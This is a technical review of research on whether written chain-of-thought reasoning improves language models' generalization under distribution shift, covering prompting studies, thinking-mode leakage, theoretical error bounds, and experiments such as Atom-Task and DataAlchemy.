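# When step-by-step reasoning helps or harms generalization outside the training distribution

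## What is being compared: written reasoning, direct answers and kinds of distribution shift

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. It can answer a question directly or first write out intermediate steps, which researchers call a chain of thought. These steps greatly improve accuracy on some problems, mostly mathematical ones, but make little difference or even reduce accuracy on others. Most of the early evidence came from standard test sets, whose problems may closely resemble the training data. The effect of the steps is less clear when the test problems differ from that data, and it depends on what differs and on what the written reasoning is compared with.

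### How a model produces an answer

A model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. From all the tokens so far it computes a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole response y₁, …, yₙ to a prompt x is therefore a product:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

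In direct answering, the model outputs only the answer. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the number 1854, which is output as two tokens, "185" and "4". With a chain of thought, the model might first write "1856 minus 2 equals" and then those two tokens. If q is the question, z the written steps and a the answer, the answer comes from p(a | q, z) instead of p(a | q). The weights are the same in both cases, but with a chain of thought the model runs more times before it answers, and each run takes the earlier output as input. In theory, this extends the range of problems a model can solve.

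In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) prompted the model twice for each question. The first prompt was the question followed by "Let's think step by step", which the model continued. The second prompt contained the question, that sentence and the model's continuation, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". They took the next number the model produced as its answer.

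*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) includes a word problem that shows the effect of written reasoning. A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. When the model answered directly, it gave 27. When it wrote out the steps, it calculated 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct. A wrong number in the first step would have carried into the second.

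### Prompting, training on traces and reinforcement learning

People use the word "reasoning" for a way of prompting and for two ways of training, and results for one may not hold for the others.

Prompting leaves the weights alone. Wei and colleagues put eight worked solutions in front of the question; Kojima and colleagues used a single sentence.

Training on written traces, a form of supervised fine-tuning, changes a model's weights so that it reproduces the steps in example solutions. *DeepSeek-R1-Distill* is a typical model trained this way. According to *Thinking Out Loud* (2025), its training set had 800,000 examples, including 600,000 long reasoning chains from a larger model.

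In reinforcement learning, the model writes several attempts at a problem without being given a solution to copy, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the kind of text that led to right answers more probable. Most commercial "reasoning models" are trained this way, usually after a round of training on traces. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), concludes that training on traces tends to lower accuracy outside the training distribution and that reinforcement learning afterwards recovers part of the loss.

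*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) uses "reasoning" for three different things: a built-in thinking mode for Qwen3, a larger thinking budget for GPT-5, and a step-by-step prompt for Llama 3.1. On one test set, Qwen3 gained about 5 percentage points with reasoning, while Llama fell from 30.02% to 27.38%. On a second test set, Llama rose from 12.80% to 36.29% with reasoning, so the first results are not enough to conclude that prompting for reasoning hurts and training models to reason helps.

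### Kinds of distribution shift, and shortcuts

A test problem is in distribution if it comes from the same population as the training problems. Otherwise, it is out of distribution. Distribution shift is any difference between the training and test populations. The different kinds of shift are easiest to see in toy tasks.

| Kind of shift | Training problems | Test problem |
|---|---|---|
| New combination of known steps (compositional shift) | Reverse a word; or move every letter one place along the alphabet | Reverse a word, then move every letter |
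| New operation | The same two tasks | Delete every vowel |
| Greater length | Join the last letters of a two-word name | Do the same for a four-word name |
| Altered format | "Reverse: LAMP" | "How would LAMP look in a mirror-order spelling?" |
| Reversed cue | Multiple-choice questions where the longest option is usually right | Questions where the longest option is usually wrong |

The length example is a real experiment. Wei and colleagues showed models two-word names and tested them on names of three and four words. Direct answering failed. With written steps the largest models solved a good share of the longer names, though fewer than of the two-word ones. (The "training problems" here were examples in the prompt. Nobody outside the companies knows how often similar puzzles occurred in the models' actual training data.)

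A seemingly trivial change of format can affect accuracy. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) removed the options from multiple-choice questions with numerical answers. Qwen3-32B's accuracy with thinking mode off fell from 77.8% to 52.6%. Some of the drop came from losing lucky guesses, but the model also could no longer check its work against the options.

The last row of the table involves a shortcut, or heuristic, which is a simple rule such as "pick the longest option" that predicts the answer on familiar data but fails once its cue stops being informative. On the training distribution, a model that follows this rule can get similar scores to one that works out the answer, so ordinary tests do not distinguish them. Reversing the cue does distinguish them, because the rule then produces systematically wrong answers. Benchmark writers use the same method in less artificial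 settings. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) includes a version of the puzzle about ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river, with added weight limits that make the textbook solution impossible, so a model that gives the familiar answer gets it wrong.

### The early results, and what has changed

Prompting for written reasoning produced large gains in 2022 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Worked examples raised the accuracy of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model from 17.9% to 56.9%, and Kojima and colleagues raised an OpenAI model's accuracy from 10.4% to 40.7% with their one-sentence prompt. Their prompt produced no such gain on commonsense tests, and on one of them accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6%.

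Wei and colleagues also ran controls to test why written reasoning improved accuracy. Accuracy stayed at about the level of direct answering when the model printed a row of dots before the answer, which gave it extra tokens with no content, and when it wrote the reasoning after the answer. The benefit therefore depended on both the content of the steps and their position before the answer. It appeared only in models of roughly 100 billion parameters; smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly.

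Two years later, Sprague and colleagues examined how general the benefit was. They searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared chain of thought with direct answering, for a total of 1,218 comparisons. The average gain was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or tracking the state of a coin), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. The average score on all other tasks combined rose from 56.1% to 56.8%. Their own experiments, with 14 models and 20 datasets, showed the same pattern. On MMLU, a broad exam of school and university subjects, up to 95% of the gain came from questions with an equals sign in the question or the model's output.

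They then split the work into making a plan and carrying it out. On many datasets, having a plan accounted for little of the benefit. Most of it came from executing the steps and keeping track of results, which an ordinary program given the model's plan usually did better than the model.

This is good evidence about which tasks benefit from prompting but weaker evidence about distribution shift, because the study sorted problems by subject and did not measure how far they were from the training data.

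Since then, many models have begun to write steps without being asked. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, asked eight models 198 doctoral-level science questions, 25 times each. Telling the reasoning models to think step by step raised the scores of o3-mini and o4-mini by about 3 points and lowered that of Gemini Flash 2.5 by 3.3. The non-reasoning models gained more on average, up to 13.5 points, but some became less consistent. The share of questions that Gemini Pro 1.5 answered correctly on all 25 tries fell by 17.2 points.

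The benefit also seems to have spread beyond mathematics. Patel and colleagues tested 11 models at several thinking levels on problems written for the study. Going from medium to high thinking raised the models' ability score (in logits, a scale based on log-odds) by 0.26 for logical reasoning, 0.22 for quantitative reasoning, and 0.12 to 0.13 for world knowledge and for spatial and intuitive problems. These last gains are about half the size of those for logical and quantitative reasoning, but Sprague and colleagues had found almost no gain outside mathematics and logic. However, *Post-Reasoning* (2026) cites a benchmark with 72 domains, largely simple factual questions, where thinking helps little or not at all.

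### Why a fair comparison is hard

Even with one model and one dataset, the measured benefit of written reasoning can depend on how the prompt asks for the answer. Kojima and colleagues tested StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several facts, with two phrases for drawing out the answer, which differed in ways that had nothing to do with reasoning. With one phrase, direct answering scored 12.7% and chain of thought 54.8%, a gain of 42 points. With the other, the scores were 54.3% and 52.3%, a small loss. Sprague and colleagues add that written steps use more computation, and that a fair test would give direct answering the same amount, for instance by combining its answers to several prompts.

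Many comparisons use different models, though. *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, on tasks where deliberation makes people perform worse, reports a 36.3% drop in accuracy for OpenAI's o1-preview relative to GPT-4o answering directly. Those two models also differ in their training, so that figure alone does not isolate the effect of the steps. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) retracts its own claim, based on such a comparison, that tuning for reasoning makes models worse at emotional support. Three reasoning models had scored about 2 points below different chat models, but when the researchers switched thinking on and off within the same model, in 11 such pairs, they found no effect.

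Using the "instruct" version of a reasoning model as the control is better, but instruct models can also write out their reasoning. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compares the two types across seven model families. The reasoning models corrected themselves in 21–55% of responses, against 3–15% for the instruct models. But on two of the text benchmarks, the instruct models wrote out plans almost as often as the reasoning models did (84–92% of responses against 87–91%), so the comparison there is between two styles of chain of thought and doesn't test direct answering.

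Companies rarely disclose their training data. Without it, one can't tell whether a test problem is out of distribution, or even whether the model has seen it before. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) raises this doubt about standard benchmarks in general, and Sprague and colleagues list it among their limitations. Patel and colleagues kept all 820 of their problems private until they had tested the models, so the models could not have memorised the answers, though they may have seen similar types of problem.

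### Leakage between thinking and non-thinking modes

Hybrid models have both a thinking and a non-thinking mode, so they allow a comparison of reasoning and direct answers using the same weights. *GRADE* (2026), a study of AI tutors, says that switching Qwen3's mode "isolates reasoning's effect on classification". That may not be fully true, because the model can still reason in its answer when thinking mode is off. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that in thinking mode, a Qwen3 model writes its reasoning between an opening and a closing marker and then answers. In non-thinking mode, the software inserts both markers with nothing between them, and the model continues from there.

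Models very often still reason in their visible text when thinking is turned off. Lei and colleagues tested six models with thinking off, or at its minimum for the one model that can't turn it off completely, and had another model judge whether the visible text before the answer contained an actual inference. Five human annotators agreed with this judge 98.8% of the time on average.

| Type of question | Visible inference, thinking off | Same, with an added instruction to give no reasoning |
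|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5.15% | 0.12% |
| Multiple choice | 45.57% | 5.39% |
| Open-ended mathematics | 99.69% | 62.00% |

The switch almost fully separates reasoning from direct answering on a task with two possible labels, but barely does so on open-ended mathematics. The stricter instruction reduces the leakage, but it also lowers accuracy on the open-ended problems by about 15 points. Starting the model's reply with "The answer is" lowered the accuracy of four models on these problems from 83.78% to 32.76%. It also produced empty answer boxes and reasoning crammed inside the box, so the awkward format may explain part of the drop. All these figures describe visible text and do not measure computation inside the network.

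A model's label is also a poor guide to whether it answers directly. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Path-Lock Expert* that Qwen3-4B-Instruct, released as a non-thinking model, averages 9,932 tokens per answer on problems from AIME, a hard American mathematics competition.

Leakage can also distort claims about training. Zhu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to Qwen3-8B in non-thinking mode only, and its accuracy on AIME problems rose from 17% to 43%. Its answers also grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, and words such as "wait" became ten times as common. Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, measured how much of such gains comes from the thinking mode the model already had. They computed the difference between the average internal activations in each mode, v = h(think) − h(no-think). Adding a multiple of v to the original model's activations in non-thinking mode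 reproduced 92–110% of the best gain from training. In nine trained versions, subtracting the amount of v that training had added removed 42–79% of the gain. Random directions had essentially no effect, so simple damage to the model is an unlikely explanation.

A cleaner design is to train the models being compared from one starting point. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, did this with a 7-billion-parameter model, training one version only on long reasoning, another only on short solutions, and a third as a hybrid. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the hybrid scored 86.1% with thinking on and 77.4% with it off, so thinking seems to add about 9 points. The long-reasoning and short-solution models scored 86.7% and 53.1%, a gap of about 34 points. Even this larger gap does not compare reasoning with direct answering, because the short solutions averaged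 430 tokens, enough for plenty of written steps. To compare reasoning with bare answers, researchers need to control the models' training data, including whether the examples contain any steps.

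## How written steps turn an unfamiliar problem into familiar ones

A kind of problem can be absent from a model's training data even though every step of its solution appears there in other problems. If the model writes the steps one at a time, each is familiar and only the combination is new. Most theories of why chain of thought helps under distribution shift build on this idea. They predict gains for new combinations of known steps, and often for longer problems too, but they give no reason to expect gains when the individual steps are new.

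### A multiplication example

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought*, illustrate the idea with 7 × 26. Suppose the training data contained only products of two single digits, multiplications by 10, and additions. The model has then never seen a one-digit number times a two-digit number, but it can reach the answer through four questions of kinds it has seen:

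1. 7 × 2 = 14
2. 10 × 14 = 140
3. 7 × 6 = 42
4. 140 + 42 = 182

The same four questions work for every product of a one-digit and a two-digit number.

To turn this into mathematics, let g be the function that gives correct answers and f the model's own answers. A fixed recipe, which Zhang and colleagues call a chain rule, produces each new question from the original problem and the earlier questions and answers. If the model makes a mistake on the way, it may arrive at a different last question from the one that correct answers would have led to. Call the last question Q_f when the model supplies the earlier answers and Q_g when they are all correct. With ℓ measuring how far apart two answers are and E standing for the average over test problems, the average error of the final answer (the "reasoning risk") obeys

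reasoning risk ≤ E[ℓ(f(Q_f), f(Q_g))] + E[ℓ(f(Q_g), g(Q_g))]

The first term on the right, the trajectory-mismatch risk, measures how much the model's final answer changes because its earlier mistakes led it to the wrong last question. The second term, the oracle-trajectory risk, is the model's error on the last question when everything before it was correct.

Suppose a model gives 7 × 6 = 48 and does the rest correctly. Its last question is then 140 + 48, and it answers 188. Given the correct last question, 140 + 42, it would have answered 182. If ℓ is the absolute difference, the mismatch term is 6 and the oracle term is 0. If a model instead multiplies correctly but gives 140 + 42 = 172, the mismatch term is 0 and the oracle term is 10.

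The proof needs only the triangle inequality and the assumption that the recipe works, meaning that correct answers at every step lead to the correct final answer. By the triangle inequality, the distance from the model's answer to the correct one is at most the distance via a third point, here f(Q_g).

The oracle term is where familiarity comes in. It is an ordinary error rate, but on questions like 140 + 42 instead of 7 × 26. Zhang and colleagues point out that this makes it a case of domain adaptation, the study of models trained on one population of data and used on another. Existing results in that field give bounds of the form

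oracle-trajectory risk ≤ error on the training data's distribution + distance between that distribution and the transformed questions + a term that does not depend on the model

The same kind of bound applies to direct answering, with the original questions in place of the transformed ones. Written steps therefore help to the extent that they move the test questions closer to the training data. The mismatch term reduces this gain and can grow quickly with the number of steps.

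Two features of this set-up limit what it can explain. First, the oracle term covers only the last question, so the mismatch term has to capture the harm from an unfamiliar question in the middle of the chain. Second, Zhang and colleagues take the recipe as given, but a real model has to come up with the decomposition itself, and splitting 26 into 20 and 6 may be the part it has never seen.

### How the errors of single steps add up

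In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) describe a chain of thought as one predictor used T times. At each step, the model takes the current state, which is the most recent stretch of text, and writes k tokens that become part of the next state. The last k tokens are the answer. The training data consists only of isolated steps, each pairing a state with the correct next k tokens. It contains no complete solutions and no questions paired with final answers.

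Their Theorem 1 bounds the error on the whole problem:

final risk ≤ (B · k / log 2) × (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T)

Here rᵢ is the model's average loss on step i when the state before it is correct. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token, capped at B.

The argument rests on the first mistake in each chain that goes wrong. Until then, the model's state is identical to the correct one, so its loss is the same as on isolated steps. At the first wrong token, the model gave some other token a higher probability than the correct one, so the correct one's probability was at most 1/2. The loss is therefore at least log 2 on that token and at least (log 2)/k averaged over the step. Since the loss on the final answer can't exceed B, dividing B by (log 2)/k gives the factor in the theorem.

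The factor depends on the number of tokens per step but not on the number of steps. Long chains still accumulate error, because the sum in the brackets has T terms. If each step fails independently 1% of the time and the model never recovers, a nine-step chain fails 8.6% of the time, close to the 9% one gets by adding the error rates. Liang and colleagues construct a task that behaves this way, so no general argument based only on the errors of single steps can remove the growth with T. The factor can also be large, about 66 with ten tokens per step and a cap that corresponds to a probability of 1%, so the theorem helps explain how errors scale but can't be used to predict a model's accuracy.

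In practice one knows only the losses on the training examples, not the true average losses. With n examples per step, the gap between the two is of order 1/√n for a single step, and treating the T steps separately gives a total gap of order T/√n. But the same predictor handles all the steps, so Liang and colleagues can pool the nT examples. The gaps then partly cancel, and the total is of order √(T/n). Making the chain four times as long doubles this total, and using four times as many examples per step returns it to its original size.

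This assumes that n stays fixed as chains get longer. If the total number of examples is fixed instead, longer chains leave fewer for each step, and the term grows in proportion to T. It also covers only the error from limited data. If even the best predictor of its type makes some mistakes on each step, those mistakes add up separately.

### Chains longer than any in training

Liang and colleagues tested these ideas on Atom-Task, in which a model applies a list of operations to a string of Greek letters. The five operations are reversing the string, swapping letters in fixed pairs, duplicating every letter, removing repeated neighbours, and moving the first letter to the end. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on several training sets, each containing about 5,000 single operations in total. They trained one version of the model to write the result of every operation and another to give only the final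 string. The table shows accuracy on 500 new problems of each length.

| Training problems | Answer format | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | Written steps | 91.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Single operations | Direct | 10.9% | 7.0% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Three-step chains | Written steps | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
| Three-step chains | Direct | 75.9% | 30.2% | 11.0% | 5.1% |
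| Three- and five-step chains | Written steps | 100.0% | 97.9% | 94.0% | 90.4% |
| Three- and five-step chains | Direct | 51.0% | 26.6% | 12.2% | 5.7% |

After training on three-step problems, the model that wrote out its steps solved most nine-step problems. The model that answered directly did reasonably well on three-step problems, but its accuracy fell sharply on longer ones. The comparison is slightly biased towards written steps, because 1,666 three-step problems give the first model about 5,000 intermediate results to learn from and the second only 1,666 final answers.

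The results are much worse in the rows for single operations, which match the theorem's assumptions most closely. An accuracy of 91.8% on three-step problems implies about 97% per step. At that rate the model should solve 77% of nine-step problems, but it solved 22%. It must therefore be less accurate on a step in a long chain than on the same step in a short one, probably because the states look different. Training on single operations never includes a list with eight more operations to apply, and the duplicate operation can make the string longer than any in training. Training on isolated steps was therefore not quite enough, but a modest number of three-step examples made up most of the difference.

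Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, reach a similar conclusion with their own string-transformation tasks. They distinguish skills, such as applying one transformation, from "routing", or how a solution selects and reuses intermediate results. A model needs both, and isolated exercises teach only skills. In their experiments, models trained on composite traces generalized better than models trained on isolated skills, and were just as accurate on the single skills.

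The two papers differ on whether every operation has to appear in a composite example. Liang and colleagues trained models on single operations and chains, leaving one operation out of all the chains. With written steps, these models still solved 85–97% of five-step problems, depending on which operation was missing, compared with 17–36% for direct answering. Kong and colleagues withheld a skill from the reinforcement-learning stage of training and found that only composite problems using the skill, not isolated practice, could make up for the omission.

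The difference in training methods may be the whole explanation. The format could also explain it, because in Atom-Task the model copies out the remaining operations at every step, so chaining looks the same whichever operation comes next.

### Why the current state has to be on the page

The theory assumes that each state contains everything the next step needs. Liang and colleagues tested this by removing the running record from the Atom-Task traces, so that steps no longer repeated their input and the remaining operations. Average accuracy fell from 96.9% to 95.6% on three-step problems and from 85.4% to 67.6% on seven-step problems, where results also varied much more between training runs. The original list was still in the prompt, so the model could in principle have worked out where it was. Having to do so seems to have made each step less simple and familiar, especially in longer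 chains.

*Beyond In-Distribution Success* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger effect on a task where the model recovers linear equations from data and then uses them. The reasoning traces normally repeat the relevant variables and equations before each sub-task. Removing the repetition lowered accuracy on new problem sizes from 94.7% to 12.6% on one version of the task and from 95.2% to 55.8% on another. But accuracy on the training problems also fell, from 97.4% to 43.6% on the first version. Some of the repetition's apparent benefit under distribution shift therefore comes from helping the model learn the task in the first place.

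They offer an explanation based on attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier tokens. In the type of model they used, attention to distant tokens tends to weaken, and limited numerical precision can make the weakest signals disappear. Copying a fact closer to where the model uses it avoids the problem.

### Learning from overlapping pieces of the world

Atom-Task models learn from traces written for them. Ordinary text seldom includes such traces, yet models could benefit from written steps before anyone trained them on worked solutions. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) proposes that this is related to how text is organised. A document usually covers a few closely related things. An encyclopedia article on France names its capital, and the article on Paris describes the city's climate, but few passages link France to the climate of its capital. A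 model that first writes "the capital of France is Paris" can connect two pieces of text it has learned well.

In terms of probability, a model may have seen A together with B and B together with C, but never A with C. If A affects C only through B, then

P(C | A) = Σ_B P(C | B) · P(B | A)

and both factors on the right are easy to learn from data. Prystawski and colleagues call this pattern the locality of experience.

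They prove this for a simple case in which the variables form a chain, the learner sees only neighbouring pairs, and a penalty pulls its predictions towards a uniform guess. The best prediction for neighbours is then a mixture of the true probability and a uniform guess. For variables further apart, which the learner never sees together, the best direct prediction is just the uniform guess. Linking up the predictions for neighbours gives a mixture again, with some weight λ on the true probability. Its squared bias is (1 − λ)² times that of the direct prediction, so it is always smaller.

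Prystawski and colleagues generated data from random networks of 100 variables, each either 0 or 1, in which some variables influence others. They trained a small version of GPT-2 from scratch on a million samples per network. Each sample gave the values of a variable and some of its neighbours, and 25 pairs of strongly related variables never appeared in the same sample. The model then had to estimate the probability of one variable in such a pair given the other, either directly or after choosing other variables and generating their values.

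The model's estimates were clearly better when it generated other variables first, and almost as good as when the researchers chose the best intermediate variables for it. Nobody had trained the model to reason, and its "steps" were the same kind of text it had learned to produce. Irrelevant intermediate variables didn't help. Wei and colleagues likewise found that extra tokens without content, in their case a row of dots, didn't help.

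The benefit disappeared in two control conditions. When each sample contained nearly all the variables, direct prediction did as well as reasoning. When the samples grouped variables that had little influence on each other, the model had no reliable steps to link, and its estimates stayed close to each variable's overall frequency. Steps were also unnecessary for strongly related pairs that had occurred together in the local training data, because the direct estimates were already almost exact, with a mean squared error of 0.003 to 0.004. This could be one reason thinking adds so little on simple factual questions, if the question and its answer often occur in the same passage.

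Reasoning also reduced the amount of training data needed. When the model trained on local samples and reasoned before answering, it came very close to the true probabilities after about 120 million tokens. A model that trained on complete samples, including the pairs in question, and answered directly needed more than three times as much training to do equally well. However, the reasoning estimates were averages over ten generated chains, and they were poor with only a few chains. Direct prediction ran the model only once, so the reasoning method used considerably more computation at test time.

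### Can more direct examples close the gap?

If a direct model fails on new combinations only because it has seen too few problems, more data should fix the failure. Wang and colleagues tested this on two tasks. They trained six-layer versions of the transformer, the standard type of language model, from scratch.

The first task is to count the ways of reaching the end of a row of positions, some of them blocked, in jumps of one, two or three places. The number of ways to reach an open position is the sum of the numbers for the previous three positions, so a step-by-step solution repeats one small addition. The second task is to find the length of the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers, which is 2 for the list 48, 49, 26, 47. For each of these tasks, one model learned from questions with only the answers and another from questions with complete traces. The third is the equation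 task, which had two versions with different numbers of variables and equations. For this task, the researchers fine-tuned an existing model, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct.

| Task | Direct, training sizes | Direct, new size | Written steps, training sizes | Written steps, new size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path counting | 83% | 21% | 100% | 81% |
| Longest increasing subsequence | 97% | 14% | 99.5% | 75% |
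| Equations, version 1 | 39% | 2% | 100% | 95.9% |
| Equations, version 2 | 49% | 12.6% | 95% | 90.5% |

Scoring was stricter for the models that wrote out steps, because they had to get the intermediate values right as well as the answer. On the equation task, the models that answered directly did poorly even at the sizes they had trained on, so path counting and subsequences are better tests of generalization.

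Adding data barely helped direct answering at the new size. With 10 million examples, the direct models were almost perfect at the training sizes but reached only about 30% at the new one. Models trained on full traces reached 55–75% at the new size with between 1,000 and 10,000 examples. The greater length of the traces can't explain the difference. Ten thousand traces of the maximum length, 524 tokens, contain about 5 million tokens, fewer than the answers alone in 10 million direct examples.

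Wang and colleagues also made training sets by keeping each step of a trace with a certain probability. Models that saw 70% or all of the steps did better at the new size than direct models, but with only 30–50% of the steps, accuracy at the new size fell. In preliminary tests, leaving out a fixed portion of every trace also lowered it substantially. A trace with gaps forces the model to learn jumps across several steps, and each jump is a small compositional problem. To explain the drop, Wang and colleagues assume that each omitted step independently lowers the chance of success by a fraction ε, so that l omissions leave an accuracy of (1 − ε)ˡ, though real steps are unlikely to be that independent.

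In both from-scratch tasks, the test length lies between the training lengths. The path-counting models trained on rows of 20 and 40 positions and were tested on rows of 30, while the subsequence models trained on lists of 4 and 16 numbers and were tested on lists of 10. This makes the failure of direct answering more striking, since it occurred even between two familiar lengths. But these results don't show that written steps help a model solve problems longer than any it trained on. Atom-Task is better evidence for that.

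Wang and colleagues' theory of their results depends on the in-between length. The first 30 steps of a 40-step solution are the solution to a 30-step problem, so a training set with enough long traces contains the shorter ones as beginnings. They show that the distribution shift shrinks as the training data cover more of these beginnings. But this can't be the main reason for the 81% on path counting, because a row of 30 positions, each open or blocked, has over a billion possible forms, and even 10 million training rows would cover less than 1% of them. The models must have learned the repeated addition itself, as we would expect from Zhang's and Liang's accounts.

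### What changes inside the network

Yao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Explicit CoT Training*, looked for the difference inside a model. They used questions that combine two facts. For example, asking when a person's spouse was born requires knowing who the spouse is and when the spouse was born. The question doesn't name the spouse, which researchers call the bridge entity. The study's own data were artificial, with 2,000 entities and 200 relations. An eight-layer model was trained on all the individual facts, but on two-fact questions built from only 95% of them. The out-of-distribution test combined facts from the remaining 5%.

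A model trained on direct answers learned to combine facts from the 95%, but only long after it had memorised its training data. It never learned to combine facts from the other 5%, even after millions of training steps. A model trained to write the bridge entity first reached near-perfect accuracy on new combinations of the 95% within about 4,000 steps and also made large gains on the other 5%.

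Yao and colleagues translated each layer's activations into the tokens they would produce if the network stopped there, to see where the bridge entity appears. They also replaced individual activations to see which affected the result. In the direct model, the lower layers find the bridge entity by layer 5, and the upper layers have to use it to look up the second fact. The model trained on traces finds the bridge entity at layer 3 for the familiar facts and layer 5 for the others, then writes it down. It then runs again from the first layer with the bridge entity as input, ignoring the first half of the question.

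Written steps probably help mainly because the second stage looks like an ordinary question about a single fact, which the model has seen many times. The direct model has to retrieve the second fact in its upper layers, and it never practised doing so for the 5%. Yao and colleagues suggest that finding the bridge entity earlier helps because it leaves more layers for the second fact, but that explanation seems unnecessary, since the second stage has all eight layers available anyway.

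Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, tested this explanation by changing only the training data. They used the same kind of two-fact task, with 200 entities and 20 relations, and a model that answered directly. Besides the normal examples, they presented each fact on its own in the position of a question's second fact, with a meaningless placeholder to fill the space. The model's accuracy on combinations of the held-out facts rose from near zero to perfect, although it had never seen any of those facts combined.

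The method failed when only the held-out facts appeared in the new position, because nothing then connected that position to the combinations the model had learned. It also failed without any two-fact questions in training, and it worked only partly when some of the held-out facts appeared in the new position. Direct answering can thus generalize to new combinations, at least in artificial tasks with two steps. Written steps can achieve this without such careful arrangement of the training data, because once the model has written down the bridge entity, it can use a fact that it learned in only one position.

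### From artificial tasks to word problems

Two of these papers also report results for existing models fine-tuned on MetaMathQA, a collection of mathematics problems with worked solutions, and tested on the word problems of GSM8K. The results for trained versions of Qwen2.5-3B agree closely. Liang and colleagues report 79.2% accuracy after training on worked solutions and 19.4% after training on bare answers, while Yao and colleagues report 78.8% and 19.2%. But for the model before fine-tuning, Liang and colleagues report 64.4% and Yao and colleagues report 14.6%, probably because they prompted it or extracted its answers differently. Training on bare answers therefore appears to lower accuracy by 45 points in the first paper and raise it by 4.6 points in the second.

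Liang and colleagues also chose training problems that differed from GSM8K in topic, number of steps or size of the answer. Accuracy stayed between 78.6% and 79.5%. But all the training problems came from the same family as the test, so the shift was mild, and the untrained model may already have been able to solve such problems.

Experiments with faulty traces support the same conclusion. Yao and colleagues removed or falsified calculations in the worked solutions. In a shorter training run, Qwen2.5-3B scored 68.8% at the highest noise level and 69.4% with clean data. Their small model trained from scratch was much more sensitive when both of its steps contained errors. It could learn how steps combine only from the traces. Qwen2.5-3B could already do the arithmetic, so the traces may mainly have taught it to write down its calculations.

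## What happens when the steps themselves are unfamiliar

If written steps help by turning a new problem into familiar ones, they should stop helping when the steps are new as well. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* Their models failed on new operations, as expected, but also on new combinations of operations they had already learned. The researchers took this to suggest that chain of thought mostly copies patterns from the training data. The second result conflicts with Atom-Task and similar experiments, most likely because Zhao and colleagues' training data contained very few combinations.

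### The DataAlchemy experiments

Zhao and colleagues built an artificial world called DataAlchemy, so that they would know exactly what a model had seen. The inputs are strings of four letters, of which there are 26⁴ = 456,976. One operation, labelled F1, rotates every letter 13 places along the alphabet. The other, F2, shifts the positions by one, so that the first letter moves to the end. A problem consists of a string and two labels. For APPL with F1 and F2, the correct solution is:

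1. Rotate APPL to get NCCY. The trace contains this string and the remaining label, F2.
2. Shift NCCY to get CCYN, the answer.

The researchers trained a four-layer version of GPT-2 from scratch and repeated the main tests with models of 62,000 to 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They also fine-tuned two existing models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B. The table shows how often the output exactly matched the correct output.

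| Test condition | Example of training problems, if the test is to rotate twice | Small GPT-2 | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In distribution | Rotate twice | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| New combination | The other three combinations | 0.01% | 8.52% | 0.01% |
| Partly new | Rotate, then shift | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| New operation | Shift twice | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The small model's wrong outputs resembled the correct text. Their average edit distance from it, roughly the share of symbols one would have to change, was 0.13 for new combinations and 0.30 for new operations.

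Unfamiliar strings also caused failures. Models produced no exact matches when they had seen every letter but not in the order tested, or when they were trained on the letters A to M and tested on N to Z. One model in the second group had to shift NNNQ and then rotate the result. It wrote AACE instead of NNQN for the first step, then correctly rotated AACE to get NNPR.

A model trained on four-letter strings scored 0% on strings of two, three, five and six letters. Given the five letters IGLLQ, it answered with four letters, TYYV, instead of TYYDV. Grouping the training text into segments, which exposed the model to a range of effective lengths, helped, but padding the training inputs to a fixed length did not. Models also generalized poorly to a different number of steps. After fine-tuning on two-step problems, LLaMA3-8B scored 0% on both one-step and three-step problems, and Qwen3-14B scored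 0% and 0.26% respectively.

For the format tests, the researchers inserted, deleted or replaced symbols in the question. With 5% noise, accuracy fell from 100% to 32.3% for LLaMA3-8B and to 10.0% for Qwen3-14B. With 30% noise, it was about 1% or less for both. Insertions reduced accuracy the most, and noise in the string or the operation labels reduced it more than noise elsewhere. Part of this loss has little to do with reasoning, since a question with a deleted letter is missing information that the original answer depends on.

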